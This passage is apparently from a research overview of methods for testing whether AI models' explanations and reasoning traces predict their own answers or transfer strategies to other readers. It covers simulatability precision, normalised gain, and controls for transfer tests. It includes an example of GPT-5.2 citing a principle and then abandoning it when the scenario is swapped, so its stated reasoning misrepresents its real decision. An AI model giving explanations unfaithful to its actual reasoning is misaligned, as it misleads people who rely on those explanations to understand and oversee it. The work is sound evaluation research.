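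An experimenter can separate strategy from execution by asking the model for a short program that prints the moves, and then running it. If the program is right and the model's own list of moves is wrong, the model had a good strategy but failed to execute it. The experimenter can also score strategy directly. *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) labels each solution with strategies from a library of 30 templates, typically three to five per solution. Such labels would show whether a reader at least attempted the method in the trace. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) models the chance of discovering an approach separately from the chance of carrying it out.

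The models in the puzzle experiments date from early 2025, and much stronger ones have appeared since. The puzzle sizes at which those models collapsed are therefore a poor guide to what current models can do.

### Predicting the author's answers to altered questions

Altered questions can also test whether the author uses the strategy it states. If the author's reasoning is that 7^100 leaves a remainder of 1 because 100 is a multiple of 4, its answer for 7^104 should also be 1. The reader must then predict the author's answer, right or wrong, rather than solve the problem.

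Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, introduced this test for explanations written in ordinary language, building on an older idea in research on interpretability. It has four steps:

1. A model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. Another model writes related questions that the explanation might settle.
3. A reader infers from the explanation how the first model would answer each one, or marks it as impossible to infer.
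4. The first model answers the related questions, and the experimenter compares its answers with the reader's predictions.

The main score counts only the questions that the reader could settle:

precision = correct predictions / questions on which the explanation supports a prediction

In one example, GPT-4 said that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people there don't commonly eat pork. A reader would infer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 said that it isn't. The explanation was sensible, but it gave the wrong idea of how GPT-4 would answer the question about pork belly.

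When people read the traces for yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, precision was 77.3% for GPT-3.5 and 81.1% for GPT-4. For explanations written after the answer, precision was 76.8% and 83.9%, so writing the reasoning first had no clear advantage. People's ratings of how plausible an explanation was had almost no correlation with its precision (about 0.01), which is another reason not to rely on ratings.

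A precision of 80% is hard to interpret without a baseline. Guessing gives 50% on a yes-or-no question, and a reader who expects a good model to be right would do better than that without any explanation. Chen and colleagues showed that the explanations mattered. When they made models justify the answer the models had not chosen, precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. But this compares good explanations with deliberately bad ones, not with having no explanation.

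#### Adding a baseline

The remedy is to have readers predict the answers both with and without the explanation. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) does this in two phases, with both people and language models as readers. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, did it on a larger scale, with five language models predicting the answers of 18 others. They measured the share of the possible improvement that the explanations delivered:

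normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, the normalised gain is 6/20, or 30%. The recovered share is calculated the same way, except that it uses the author's accuracy where the normalised gain uses 100%.

Some questions described a patient's age, symptoms and test results, and asked whether the patient had heart disease. For the altered version, Mayne and colleagues picked another case from the same data that differed in at most two features. Using existing cases avoids the strange questions a model might invent. Explanations improved the predictions for all 18 models, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11 to 37% of the possible gain. The conclusion also held when reasoning traces replaced the explanations meant for users.

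Mayne and colleagues tested whether a model's own explanation helps a reader guess the model's answers more than another sensible explanation would. They substituted explanations from other models that had given the same answer, and these helped less, even when the other model was stronger. This is good evidence that a model's explanation contains some information about that particular model.

Between 5 and 15% of the explanations still misled all five readers into predicting the wrong answer. For example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving on into four men and swerving into four women. It chose to drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve despite that principle.

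The result doesn't seem to extend to all kinds of question. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) looks at unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts instead of yes-or-no decisions about structured data. There, explanations from two Qwen models, one small and one very large, did not help any of five readers. Training the models to explain themselves helped weak readers but made strong ones worse. This happened because the trained models gave confident, specific predictions that were often wrong, while strong readers could presumably have guessed better on their own.

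A trace can correctly predict its author's answers without helping a reader solve new problems. The trace in the first section includes the rule that powers of 7 leave a remainder of 1 whenever the exponent ends in 0. If the author really uses that rule, the trace correctly predicts that it will answer 1 for 7^10, where the right answer is 4. The trace passes the prediction test but would mislead anyone who used it to solve the problem. If the author instead states a sound method but applies it only sometimes, the trace would help readers solve problems but could fail the prediction test. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) applies the prediction test to traces, but a high score on that test wouldn't show that other readers can reuse the strategy.

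### Controls for a transfer test

None of the three reuse experiments had all the controls needed to show that a trace conveyed a strategy:

| Experiment | Were the test problems new? | Unrelated trace | Result without the reasoning | Only problems the reader fails alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Didolkar and colleagues | Yes, from other years or another part of the set | No | No | No |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Later tasks, mostly on the same websites | No | No | No |
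| Arabzadeh and colleagues | Yes, with near-duplicates removed | No, random general passages instead | Yes, finished solutions | No |

The new problems must differ from the one in the trace, and the reader must not have seen them before. Shojaee and colleagues point out that people scored higher on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, while models scored lower, possibly because the models had seen the 2024 problems in training. The safest choice is to generate problems after choosing the reader. Generating them also lets the experimenter control how much they differ from the original and calculate in advance the answer that each kind of mistake would produce.

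Giving the reader an *unrelated trace* measures how much of the benefit comes from seeing any reasoning at all. Seeing reasoning might lead the reader to work more carefully, or to keep its answer short enough to finish. If a reader solves 20% of new problems alone, 30% with an unrelated trace and 55% with a related one, then 25 of the 35 percentage points gained come from the trace being related. Random web text can't replace this control, because it doesn't look like reasoning. The unrelated trace should have the same author, length and format as the related one.

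In an *answer-only* condition, the old answer can still help the reader, even though it is wrong for the new problem. A reader that knows only that 7^100 leaves a remainder of 1 can multiply by 7 twice and find that 7^102 leaves 4, without noticing that the remainders repeat. For 3^53 divided by 7, the old answer is no help. The gap between the full trace and the answer alone therefore matters most when only the numbers have changed.

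The test needs a reader that fails without help, because otherwise it may already have had the strategy. One or two failed attempts aren't enough, since a reader that solves a problem half the time will fail twice in a row in a quarter of cases, and would then seem to improve with any text. The experimenter should choose the problems using one batch of attempts, then measure the unaided success rate on fresh attempts at the same problems. The reader must also be able to carry out the method. Giving it a calculator or letting it write a program stops arithmetic slips from hiding a strategy it has learned.
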